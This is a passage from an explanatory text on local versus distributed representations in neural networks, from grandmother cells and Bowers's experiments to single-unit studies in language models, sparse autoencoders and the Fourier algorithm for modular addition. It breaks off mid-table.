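To add a concept to a local code, a network needs an idle unit with connections to the right units. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, and a concept that needs links to six particular units. The chance that a given unit has a particular one of these links is 1 in 100, so the chance that it has all six is 1 in 100⁶, or one in a trillion. The chance that any of the million units is suitable is therefore about one in a million. This result depends heavily on the number of links, since about 100 units would be suitable if the concept needed only two.

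A distributed code avoids the search, because small changes to many existing weights can make a new pattern stable. A new concept can also form gradually, so there is no need to choose a moment to add it. One pattern can split into two variants, whereas a local code would have to copy a unit with all its connections. But the new pattern has to be chosen well, because a random one would need large weight changes that would disrupt what the network has already learned.

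Scott Fahlman and Jerome Feldman proposed getting around the shortage of connections by linking concept units through intermediate units. In the imagined network, each unit connects to 10,000 others, which together have 100 million connections, about 100 for every unit in the network. A route between any two concept units therefore almost certainly exists, and the network can reserve the intermediate units along it. Hinton and colleagues accept that this works but consider it wasteful, because each reserved unit uses only one of its 10,000 outgoing connections.

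The argument also assumes that, after early development, a brain learns by adjusting existing connections and not by growing new ones. The argument is weak against local codes in the artificial networks that learn modular addition, because every hidden unit in them has a connection from every input unit. Any idle unit is therefore suitable, and Swaroop's networks had more idle units than they needed.

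### Binding and the superposition catastrophe

Distributed codes can become ambiguous when two items are present at once. Suppose one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Dots at (2, 3) and (5, 1) turn on the horizontal units for 2 and 5 and the vertical units for 3 and 1. Dots at (2, 1) and (5, 3) turn on the same four units, so the code doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

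A related problem arises even with only one item. If "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not, no weighted sum of single-letter units can separate words from non-words, just as no weighted sum of the small addition network's inputs gave its answers. A unit for each word would solve the problem. So would one unit for "wi" and another for "le", which could also help represent "win" and "let". Hinton and colleagues recommend shared units like these, and for sentences they propose separate groups of units for the agent of an action and for its object.

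The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called the general difficulty the superposition catastrophe. Superposition here means adding active patterns together, not storing more features than there are dimensions. In the three-unit binary code for the numbers 0 to 6, 5 is [1, 0, 1] and 2 is [0, 1, 0]. Activating both at once gives [1, 1, 1], but so does activating 6 and 1, or 4 and 3. In a one-hot code, 5 and 2 each turn on their own unit, and no other pair turns on the same two units.

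Sharing units doesn't always have this result. In the rotated code for the concepts A to D, each concept uses all four units, yet rotating the sum of A and B gives [1, 1, 0, 0], which identifies both. This works because the rotated code, unlike the binary code, has enough dimensions to give each concept its own direction. So the localist argument also needs the empirical premise that real networks have to hold so many possible items in so few units that their sums become ambiguous.

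Bowers and his colleagues tested what a network learns under this pressure in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They used a recurrent network, whose hidden units also receive their own earlier activations and so can retain items that are no longer present. They trained it to hold several words at once over the same hidden units, regardless of order. The network developed units selective for single letters and for whole words, and more of them when it had to hold more words together. In a press release, the University of Bristol gave the example of names such as Monica and Joey, which remain distinct when they are active together if each has its own unit.

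The four conditions of the 2015 follow-up show more clearly what caused the selectivity. The network had 30 input units, 200 hidden units and 30 output units. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. Bowers and colleagues trained the network on 30 or 300 of these, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine that it had to repeat in order, and then tested it on words outside the training set.

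| Training | Words in training | Recall of new words | Hidden units selective for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% correct | None |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% correct | None |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 | Very good | 33 |

The 33 units met a threshold of 0.1 on the strict measure of selectivity, which has a maximum of 1. Four of them were less active for their letter than for other letters. At a threshold of 0.5, 14 units qualified, each for a different letter. Bowers and colleagues repeated all four conditions five times, and selective units appeared only with lists drawn from the large vocabulary.

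They argue that a network that has learned only 30 words can resolve an ambiguous blend by selecting the familiar words that fit it best, but that this works poorly for new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fit, so the network needs letter codes that don't blend, and these also let it repeat words it has never seen. If that is right, distributed codes don't always generalise better, contrary to what the two-system theory of the brain assumes.

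But the experiment supports a narrower claim than the localist one. The selective units in the follow-up stood for letters, and each of the 300 words was still a combination of letters. The other 167 hidden units didn't reach even the lower threshold. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's earlier network repeated lists of familiar letters with a distributed code, so a network doesn't always need local codes to hold several items.

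Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. Removing a unit selective for a letter made the network fail, on average, on 25 per cent of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how many errors its removal would cause. Removing one unit for the letter "i", with a nearly perfect selectivity of 0.99, caused no errors, while removing another, with a selectivity of 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing "i". The second unit may have compensated for the loss of the first, but this can't explain why the network still worked without its only selective unit for "x".

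*Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) adds that highly selective units also appear in deep networks that process one item at a time, so holding several items at once can't be the only cause of such units.

### Grandmother cells

Bowers's larger aim is to explain why some neurons in the brain are so selective. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the idea of such neurons goes back to the 1960s, when Jerzy Konorski and Jerry Lettvin independently suggested that single cells or small groups of them might stand for familiar things. Lettvin's example was a cell for one's grandmother.

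In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported something similar in patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their epilepsy. One neuron in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It didn't respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Popular reports presented such neurons as grandmother cells, but *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that Quian Quiroga did not think they were, at least in the original sense.

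Later recordings confirm the selectivity and show that it extends beyond pictures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that these neurons respond, on average, to 1 to 3 per cent of the pictures shown. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name of what it showed. But these neurons often respond to associated people too. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a neuron that fired for the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films.

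Bowers argued in 2009 that such findings make localist models biologically plausible. David Plaut and James McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. In one monkey study they discuss, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The other neurons might have preferred faces the experimenters didn't show, but the selective one might have responded to some of those too.

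They also cite an estimate by Quian Quiroga's group that a familiar object activates about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or two million out of a billion. The same group concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects. Bowers suggested that these might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate concerned the share of distinct stimuli that activate a neuron, and that if 0.2 per cent of all stimuli were a single thing, there could be only 500 things in the world.

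Another objection to localist encoding is that we recognise many things we have never met before, such as a new piece of toast. If a person has one unit for toast in general, that unit can't distinguish buttered toast from plain, or one kind of bread from another. If they have a unit for every piece they have met before, and those units jointly recognise the new one, then their knowledge of toast is spread over many units and the theory is no longer localist.

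In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers repeats his answer to a similar example about a tulip on McClelland's dining table. The theory requires neurons only for familiar things, so this tulip needs its own neuron only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a neuron for tulips in general is enough, and the tulip's particular look may come from the whole set of active neurons at lower levels of the visual system. This removes the objection that a brain has too few neurons, but it relies on a distributed code for particular tulips.

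Plaut and McClelland also concede that their approach doesn't require patterns in which many neurons respond to unrelated things. They expect training to produce whatever code suits the task, with denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs and sparser activity when they don't, as in recognising faces. Their approach is therefore compatible with highly selective neurons.

Some recordings that appear to refute localism are compatible with it. In 1996 Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovée recorded 14 neurons in monkeys looking at faces. They found that the number of faces they could distinguish by the neurons' activity grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they took this as proof of a distributed code. Page objects that a neuron for his great-aunt would also respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant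 Haystacks. The neuron would therefore help distinguish his grandmother from the wrestler, although it represents neither. He simulated a localist network using 110 photographs of faces and got the same pattern of results.

Page's reanalysis also shows that a neuron's activity alone does little to settle whether a code is local or distributed. A neuron that fires most for Aniston and less for Kudrow could belong to a localist model by Page's definition or to a distributed code by Hinton and colleagues'. Bowers tries to separate the two by distinguishing what a neuron codes for from what it responds to, but Plaut and McClelland object that he never defines "codes for". One possible definition is that the neuron codes for Kudrow if the rest of the brain uses its weaker response to recognise her. Testing this would mean suppressing that response and looking for errors, which is possible in an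 artificial network but not in these patients.

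## What single units in trained networks encode

Researchers can change the activation of one unit in a language model and see which questions the model then gets wrong. Recent experiments of this kind found single units that strongly affect a model's answers about one person or place. Such selective units are a minority in the networks researchers have surveyed, and the number found depends heavily on how selectivity is measured.

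### Units for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for units dedicated to 200 well-known entities, including 48 people and 82 places, in seven language models. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They searched in three steps:

1. They gave the model prompts that mention an entity in different contexts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the hidden units at the end of the name.
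2. They expressed each activation as a distance from the unit's average on 399 general prompts, measured in standard deviations.
3. They squared a unit's mean distance over the entity's prompts and divided the result by how much the distance varied between prompts. The unit with the highest score became the candidate for that entity.

Units that respond strongly and steadily score higher. With a mean distance of 10, a unit that varies by 2 scores 50 and one that varies by 5 scores 20. For 99 per cent of the entities, the highest-scoring unit was in the first six of the 28 layers searched.

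The score doesn't account for how a unit responds to other entities, so it doesn't measure selectivity, and some units scored highest for more than one entity. One unit did so for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, another for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and a third for Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair the longer name ends with the shorter one, and Yona and colleagues took their measurements at the end of the name. But the units don't just detect a spelling. The Obama unit also scored highest for most misspellings of his name, and the Paris unit for "Paris" in several scripts.

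To test whether the model uses these units, they multiplied a unit's activation by numbers down to −3. Multiplying the Obama unit's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12 on their scale, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by −3 is more drastic than ablation, which sets the activation to 0, because it reverses and triples the unit's input to later layers. The result shows that the unit can disrupt recall of facts about Obama, but the same drop under ablation would be stronger evidence that the model needs the unit.

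They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activity at X to an average over entities, and then turned on the Obama unit. They did this for 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The beginning of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely continuations 63 per cent of the time with the right unit on, and 1.8 per cent of the time with the average alone or with another entity's unit. However, they tried nine strengths for each entity, up to one that moved the unit 200 times as far from the average as the real name did, and kept the best. This probably makes the method look more reliable than it is.

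The other models gave weaker results. The last column of the table allows up to five units per entity.

| Model | Entities whose unit passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities whose facts came back when units were turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a unit also damaged recall of the entity used for comparison. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may explain the difference, but they haven't tested this. All 200 entities were popular, so the results don't show whether a model has units for obscure entities.

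They compare the units to a vocabulary. On their account, the unit identifies who or what the text is about, which gives later layers access to facts stored across many other units. The unit would then work much like the "handle" that Hinton and colleagues described in McClelland's model, with a local code for Obama's identity and a distributed code for the facts about him.

A search for one unit per concept can miss units that respond to a few concepts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for units tied to one, two or three languages. Of the units tied to Chinese, 93.3 per cent were also tied to at least one other language, and 57.6 per cent belonged to a group shared by Chinese and Japanese. Methods that looked only for single-language units had largely missed Chinese. Chinese and Japanese have many written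 characters in common, so the shared units may respond to the script.

Some units are also hard to describe with a simple label. Arora and colleagues examined the units that a language model uses to choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". One unit is active before forms of the verb "to be" in any language. Another has high positive activations for the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative ones for various Russian nouns and pronouns. The researchers relied on short descriptions of each unit and the examples that activated it most, which don't show how it responds to inputs that activate it less strongly.

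### Where a language model stores facts

Before the work on entities, researchers looked for units tied to single facts. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues searched for "knowledge neurons" by comparing a model's activity on several wordings of the same fact. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), they then amplified or suppressed these units to check whether the model expressed the fact more or less.

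Kevin Meng and colleagues searched by layer instead of by unit. Their method, causal tracing, works as follows for the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The model reads the sentence and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher runs the noisy sentence again, but at one word and a few neighbouring layers copies in the activity from the first run. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact that activity contains.

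Meng's group used the average tracing results to choose which layer to change with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. This assumes that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

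ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. They therefore also tried four other versions of the editing task. In one, which closely matched the conditions of causal tracing, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

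Editing a layer can therefore change an answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere, perhaps because the edited layer overrides what earlier layers supply. Similarly, turning on the Obama unit can make the model name his wife, but this doesn't show that the unit or its outgoing weights store her name.

### Small networks with designed inputs

In 2017 and 2018, Bowers's group looked for local units in small networks that they could test on every example. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted a hidden unit as local for a category if a gap separated its activations for all members from its activations for everything else. A unit that switched off only for members also counted.

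Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones that belonged to one of ten categories. All members of a category had ones in the same block of 50 positions, and the other 450 positions were random. The network had one hidden layer and had to produce a pattern across 50 output units. All the networks learned the task perfectly, and usually between 0 and 10 per cent of their hidden units were local. With 500 examples, the number of local units was highest in networks with 1,000 hidden units, and their share was highest in networks with 500. The chance that one category's 50 members would separate from the other 450 examples by luck is less than one in 10⁷⁰.

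Gale and colleagues then varied the data and the network.

| Change | Effect on the number of local units |
|---|---|
| Fewer examples per category | More |
| Fewer ones in the random positions | More, with a large rise when only one in nine is a one |
| ReLU in place of an S-shaped function | Slightly more |
| One output unit per category | Very few left |
| Random zeros in the shared block | Fewer, and none once about 40% of the block is zero |
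| Switching off 90% of hidden units at random during training | From 18 to 74 on average |

One-hot outputs nearly eliminated local units in the hidden layer. This surprised the researchers, who had used distributed outputs in most runs because they feared that one output unit per category would encourage local units. They suggest that a few local units are useful, but that the network doesn't need to create them if the output layer already provides them. The networks that learn modular addition also have one output unit per answer, so this result is a reason to expect few local units in their hidden layers.

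Gale and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, can favour local codes, even though distributed codes can survive the loss of a unit. They explain this with an example. If 20 per cent of the units are off at any time, a fully distributed code always loses 20 per cent of its information, whereas a local unit is intact 80 per cent of the time and duplicates can take its place the rest of the time. The effect was clear only at high levels of dropout. With 20 per cent of the units off, the average number of local units was 16, slightly lower than without dropout.

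The inputs made local units easy to learn. If a third of the random positions are ones, a member of a category has 50 ones in that category's block and a non-member has about 17. A single hidden unit can separate the two by adding up the 50 positions. Few real concepts have such a reliable marker, and the local units depended heavily on it. When random zeros made up 40 per cent of the block, members still had about 30 ones there, but the networks learned no local units.

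In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) asked whether a network develops local units when similar inputs need unrelated outputs. Such mappings are hard for distributed codes. Examples include naming people, since two people who look alike may have different names, and understanding written words, since "cat" and "cot" are spelled alike but have unrelated meanings.

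The first experiment trained networks on 100 to 1,000 random pairs of input and output patterns. It also varied the size of the hidden layer and the proportion of ones in the input, and ran each of the 36 combinations ten times. No hidden unit reached even 0.3 on the strict measure of selectivity. The second experiment used 50 categories of ten inputs, with the same output for every input in a category. Again the networks developed no local units, whether or not the inputs in a category were similar.

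The third experiment used 400 photographs of faces, ten per person. When each photograph had its own output, no unit was selective for a photograph. When all ten photographs of a person shared one output, the network developed an average of six units selective for a person. Vankov and Bowers could not explain why this happened with faces but not with artificial categories. They conclude that arbitrary pairings create much weaker pressure for local codes than the superposition catastrophe does.

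### Object detectors in image networks

From about 2014 to 2020, much of the debate concerned networks that classify photographs. In these networks a "unit" is often a filter, a small detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A filter's activations therefore form a map of where in the image it responds.

David Bau and colleagues used these maps in 2017 in a method called Network Dissection. They had 60,000 images in which labels marked the pixels that belonged to over a thousand concepts, such as colours, materials, parts and objects. To score a filter on a concept, they took the area where the filter was active and the area that showed the concept, and divided the overlap by the total area that the two covered. A filter counted as a detector for the concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if a filter is active over 100 pixels, a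 bus covers 100, and only 8 pixels are in both, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the filter counts as a bus detector.

In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues used another test, calling a unit an object detector if more than three-quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show what this test can miss. They ran AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 categories, on 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector.

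| Question about the unit | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 images that activate it most are monarchs? | 59 |
| What share of the 1,241 monarch images do these 59 make up? | 5% |
| How many monarch images don't activate it at all? | 72 |
| If we choose the cut-off that best separates monarchs from other images, how many of the images above it are not monarchs? | Over 99% |

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because only one photograph in about 580 shows a monarch. Suppose a fairly good detector passes 90 per cent of monarchs and only 8 per cent of everything else. It passes about 1,117 monarchs and 57,600 other images, so 98 per cent of the images it passes aren't monarchs. The monarchs that the actual unit missed are better evidence against calling it a detector, since the rarity of monarchs can't explain those misses.

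No hidden unit in the sample from AlexNet's last three hidden layers met the strict test, in which every image of a category must activate the unit more than any image outside it. In the closest case, also a monarch unit, only 8 per cent of the monarch images activated the unit more than every non-monarch image did. Gale and colleagues accept that the required level of selectivity is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that such units respond to a feature more common in monarchs than in other categories. A unit for a certain wing pattern would behave this way, and it might be local for the pattern but not for the butterfly.

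A popular way of interpreting a unit is to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible. In one study, volunteers judged whether the images for each unit showed a recognisable object. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers saw an object for 59 per cent of the output units, but for under 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

Selectivity alone does not show that a unit matters to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured each unit's selectivity as the difference between its mean activation for the class that activated it most and its mean activation for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. They then held each unit at 0 and measured how much the network's error increased.

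In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a larger network trained on 1,000 classes.

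This result was influential, but the selectivity index readily gives high scores. When Gale and colleagues applied it to one layer of AlexNet, about two-thirds of the units they examined scored above 0.9. The index also measures selectivity for whole classes, and a unit that responds to wheels could be important to the network without favouring one kind of vehicle. In addition, Morcos and colleagues measured the effect of removing units on accuracy across all classes together, which can hide severe damage to one class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues later found that removing the most selective units tended to harm the classes those units favoured more than other classes.

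Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and then removed more and more units, chosen at random rather than by selectivity. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise seem to depend less on any one unit, at least in image classification.

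### Why rare features share directions

Superposition is one possible explanation for the shortage of units that each encode a single concept, and *Toy Models of Superposition* uses small networks to show when it helps. Each network receives a list of numbers, one per feature, and compresses it into a few hidden units. It is trained to reconstruct the list using the transpose of the same weight matrix, followed by a ReLU. Errors on more important features count more in the training loss.

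The network with five features and two hidden units kept only two features when all were often active. When each feature was 0 in 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. In each pair, one feature made a reading positive and the other made it negative. The ReLU removes negative readings, so the two features interfere only if both are on. When this share of zeros rose to 90 per cent, the network stored all five features, in directions equally spaced round a circle.

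To see why rarity matters, suppose the features are equally important and each is either on (1) or off (0). We compare the circle with a network that keeps two features and always outputs 0 for the other three. As in the earlier example with this circle, we subtract 0.31 from every reading and then apply the ReLU. The error is the sum of the squared mistakes, averaged over the possible combinations of on and off features.

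| Features on at once | Error with five features round the circle | Error with two features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The circle has a much lower error than the network that keeps two features when one feature is on, and a higher error when three or more are on. If each feature is on a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, 92 per cent of inputs have at most one feature on, and the average error is 0.12 for the circle and 0.30 for the two-feature network. If each feature is on half the time, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.47 and 1.50. But the two-feature network does better if it outputs the average value of each missing feature instead of 0. This cuts its error to 0.75 when features are on half the time, but only to 0.27 when they are on a tenth of the time. Sharing is therefore better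 when features are rare but worse when they are common.

How often a feature occurs can also affect whether a network represents it at all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in similar toy networks with 1,000 features, most features were either almost fully represented or ignored, and common features were more likely to be represented. Penalizing large weights changed how much superposition occurred.

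These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but they used artificial data, and "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The two hidden units in the example also have no ReLU of their own, so rotating the circle would not change the output. The model explains why features share directions but doesn't predict what any particular unit will respond to.

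### Looking for directions with sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along shared directions, examining one unit at a time will miss them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such directions in the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each activation pattern into a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Its decoder has one direction for each number and rebuilds the original pattern by adding up the directions whose numbers are not zero. Researchers treat each direction as a possible concept. They have applied the method to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

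A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the features that the original network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test the method on artificial patterns built from known directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores the results by pairing each learned direction with a different true one so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then averaging the similarity of the pairs. A similarity of 1 means that the two directions lie on the same line, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

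By a similar standard, most sparse autoencoders did badly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In the simplest test, three of the four types rebuilt the patterns well but found almost none of the true features. One type found only 3 of 3,200, even though a learned direction counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a true feature was just 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each pattern, found 99.9 per cent. In a harder test, where some features were more common than others, TopK found 43 per cent and the other types found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features found in this test were among the most common.

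An autoencoder may also have too few directions to represent each feature separately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested autoencoders with 4,096 directions on data with 16,384 features, so the autoencoders had to leave out at least three-quarters of the features or merge several into one direction.

In real language models, researchers can at least check whether two autoencoders find the same directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of text. Those trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) did nearly as well on reconstruction and several other tests as one trained on 500 million. But their directions were less reproducible, and reproducibility improved with more data. An autoencoder can therefore pass the usual tests with a set of "concepts" that another training run would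 not produce. Arora and colleagues found that single units are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder directions, which is another reason to keep studying units.

### Language models designed to be local

Some researchers want to train language models to use local codes from the start. In *Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) proposes a "locality dial", a setting that moves a model between local and distributed encoding, to make models easier to inspect in fields such as medicine and finance. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) defines localist models as ones with dedicated units for concepts.

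In practice, the dial controls attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other words in the text. The designer divides the text into blocks, and training penalises the model for attending to words in other blocks. This penalty limits which words the model draws on, but it doesn't give a concept its own unit. A model that attends to only five words may still encode "Paris" as a pattern over hundreds of units.

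The first test, described by Diederich (2025) in *AILA*, used a two-layer model with about 23 million weights and 2.1 million words of Wikipedia text. Each block was a run of five words, regardless of meaning. At the most local setting, the spread of the model's attention fell from 7.18 to 5.36 bits, which is like dividing it equally among 41 words instead of 145. An intermediate setting gave the best predictions, with 84.7 per cent of next words correct. That is remarkably high for such a small model, and other groups would need to reproduce it before anyone relies on it. The experiment used a separately trained model for each of its five settings, although Diederich presents the dial as something users can turn without retraining.

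## How a trained network encodes numbers for modular addition

Experiments on language models can show that a unit affects a model's answers about Obama, but nobody has traced the whole computation from question to answer. For small networks that do modular addition, researchers have reconstructed most of the computation. Nanda and colleagues named the algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the technique of splitting a signal into waves. The network represents each number as an angle on each of several circles, adds a and b by adding their angles, and picks the answer whose angles best match the sums across all the circles.

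### Adding angles

The algorithm uses a few frequencies. For each frequency k, it works as follows:

1. The network replaces a with two values, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It combines the values for a and b into cos(2πk(a + b)/p) and sin(2πk(a + b)/p), the coordinates of the point for a + b.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

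The network then adds up each candidate's scores over all its frequencies.

With p = 7, frequency 1 gives the two-unit circle code described earlier, with the numbers 0 to 6 in order. With frequency 2, each number is two-sevenths of a turn from the next, so the order round the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Frequency 3 gives the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat these three orders in reverse. For any odd p there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, so there are 56 for p = 113.

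Take 5 + 4 again. At frequency 1, the point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975) and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434). The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 5 and 4, the first gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is where 2 lies on the circle. The network doesn't need a separate step to wrap round, because nine steps round a circle of seven points end in the same place as two steps.

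The third step needs only a weighted sum. The score for c equals cos(2πk(a + b)/p) × cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a + b)/p) × sin(2πkc/p), and the factors that contain c are the same for every a and b, so they can serve as fixed output weights. The scores for 5 + 4 are:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
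| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

All six wrong answers must get the same total. For a wrong answer, the seven cosines for k = 0 to 6 are the horizontal coordinates of seven points evenly spaced around a circle, so they add up to 0. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. These six form three equal pairs (1 with 6, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4), so the cosines for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 add up to −0.5.

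### Why one frequency is not enough

Frequency 1 alone gives 2 the highest score, which would be enough if the network only had to rank the answers. But the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, are close behind at 0.62 each. Networks of this kind usually convert scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. This gives the answer 2 a probability of 31 per cent with frequency 1 alone and 85 per cent with all three frequencies.

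The problem is much worse for larger p. With p = 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, only 0.0015 below the right answer's score. The network could widen the gap by multiplying all scores by a constant, but a gap of 1 would require a constant of about 650 and therefore large weights, which training often penalises.

Adding frequencies works better because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. Nanda and colleagues explain this with the frequencies their transformer used, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies but −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, those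 wrong by 16, score 2.59. The right answer leads by 2.41 with these five frequencies, compared with 0.0015 with one. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer would score 56 and every other answer −0.5.

### How hidden units multiply

The second step multiplies values for a by values for b, but a unit can only add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the total. If that function is the square, the output includes a product, since (x + y)² contains 2xy. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down weights, without training, for a network with one hidden layer that solves the task.

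Write w for 2πk/p. Each hidden unit has a frequency and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which are angles that shift its waves sideways. Its weight from the input "a is 5" is cos(5w + φ₁), and its other input weights follow the same pattern, with φ₂ for b. Since the inputs are one-hot, the total that reaches the unit is cos A + cos B, where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. Squaring it gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

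The unit's weight to candidate c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). To multiply the activation by this weight, we use the rule cos X cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y) on each part:

| Part of the activation | What it adds to the score of c |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½ cos 2A | ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + φ₁ − φ₂) + ¼ cos(w(2a + c) + 3φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½ cos 2B | ¼ cos(w(2b − c) − φ₁ + φ₂) + ¼ cos(w(2b + c) + φ₁ + 3φ₂) |
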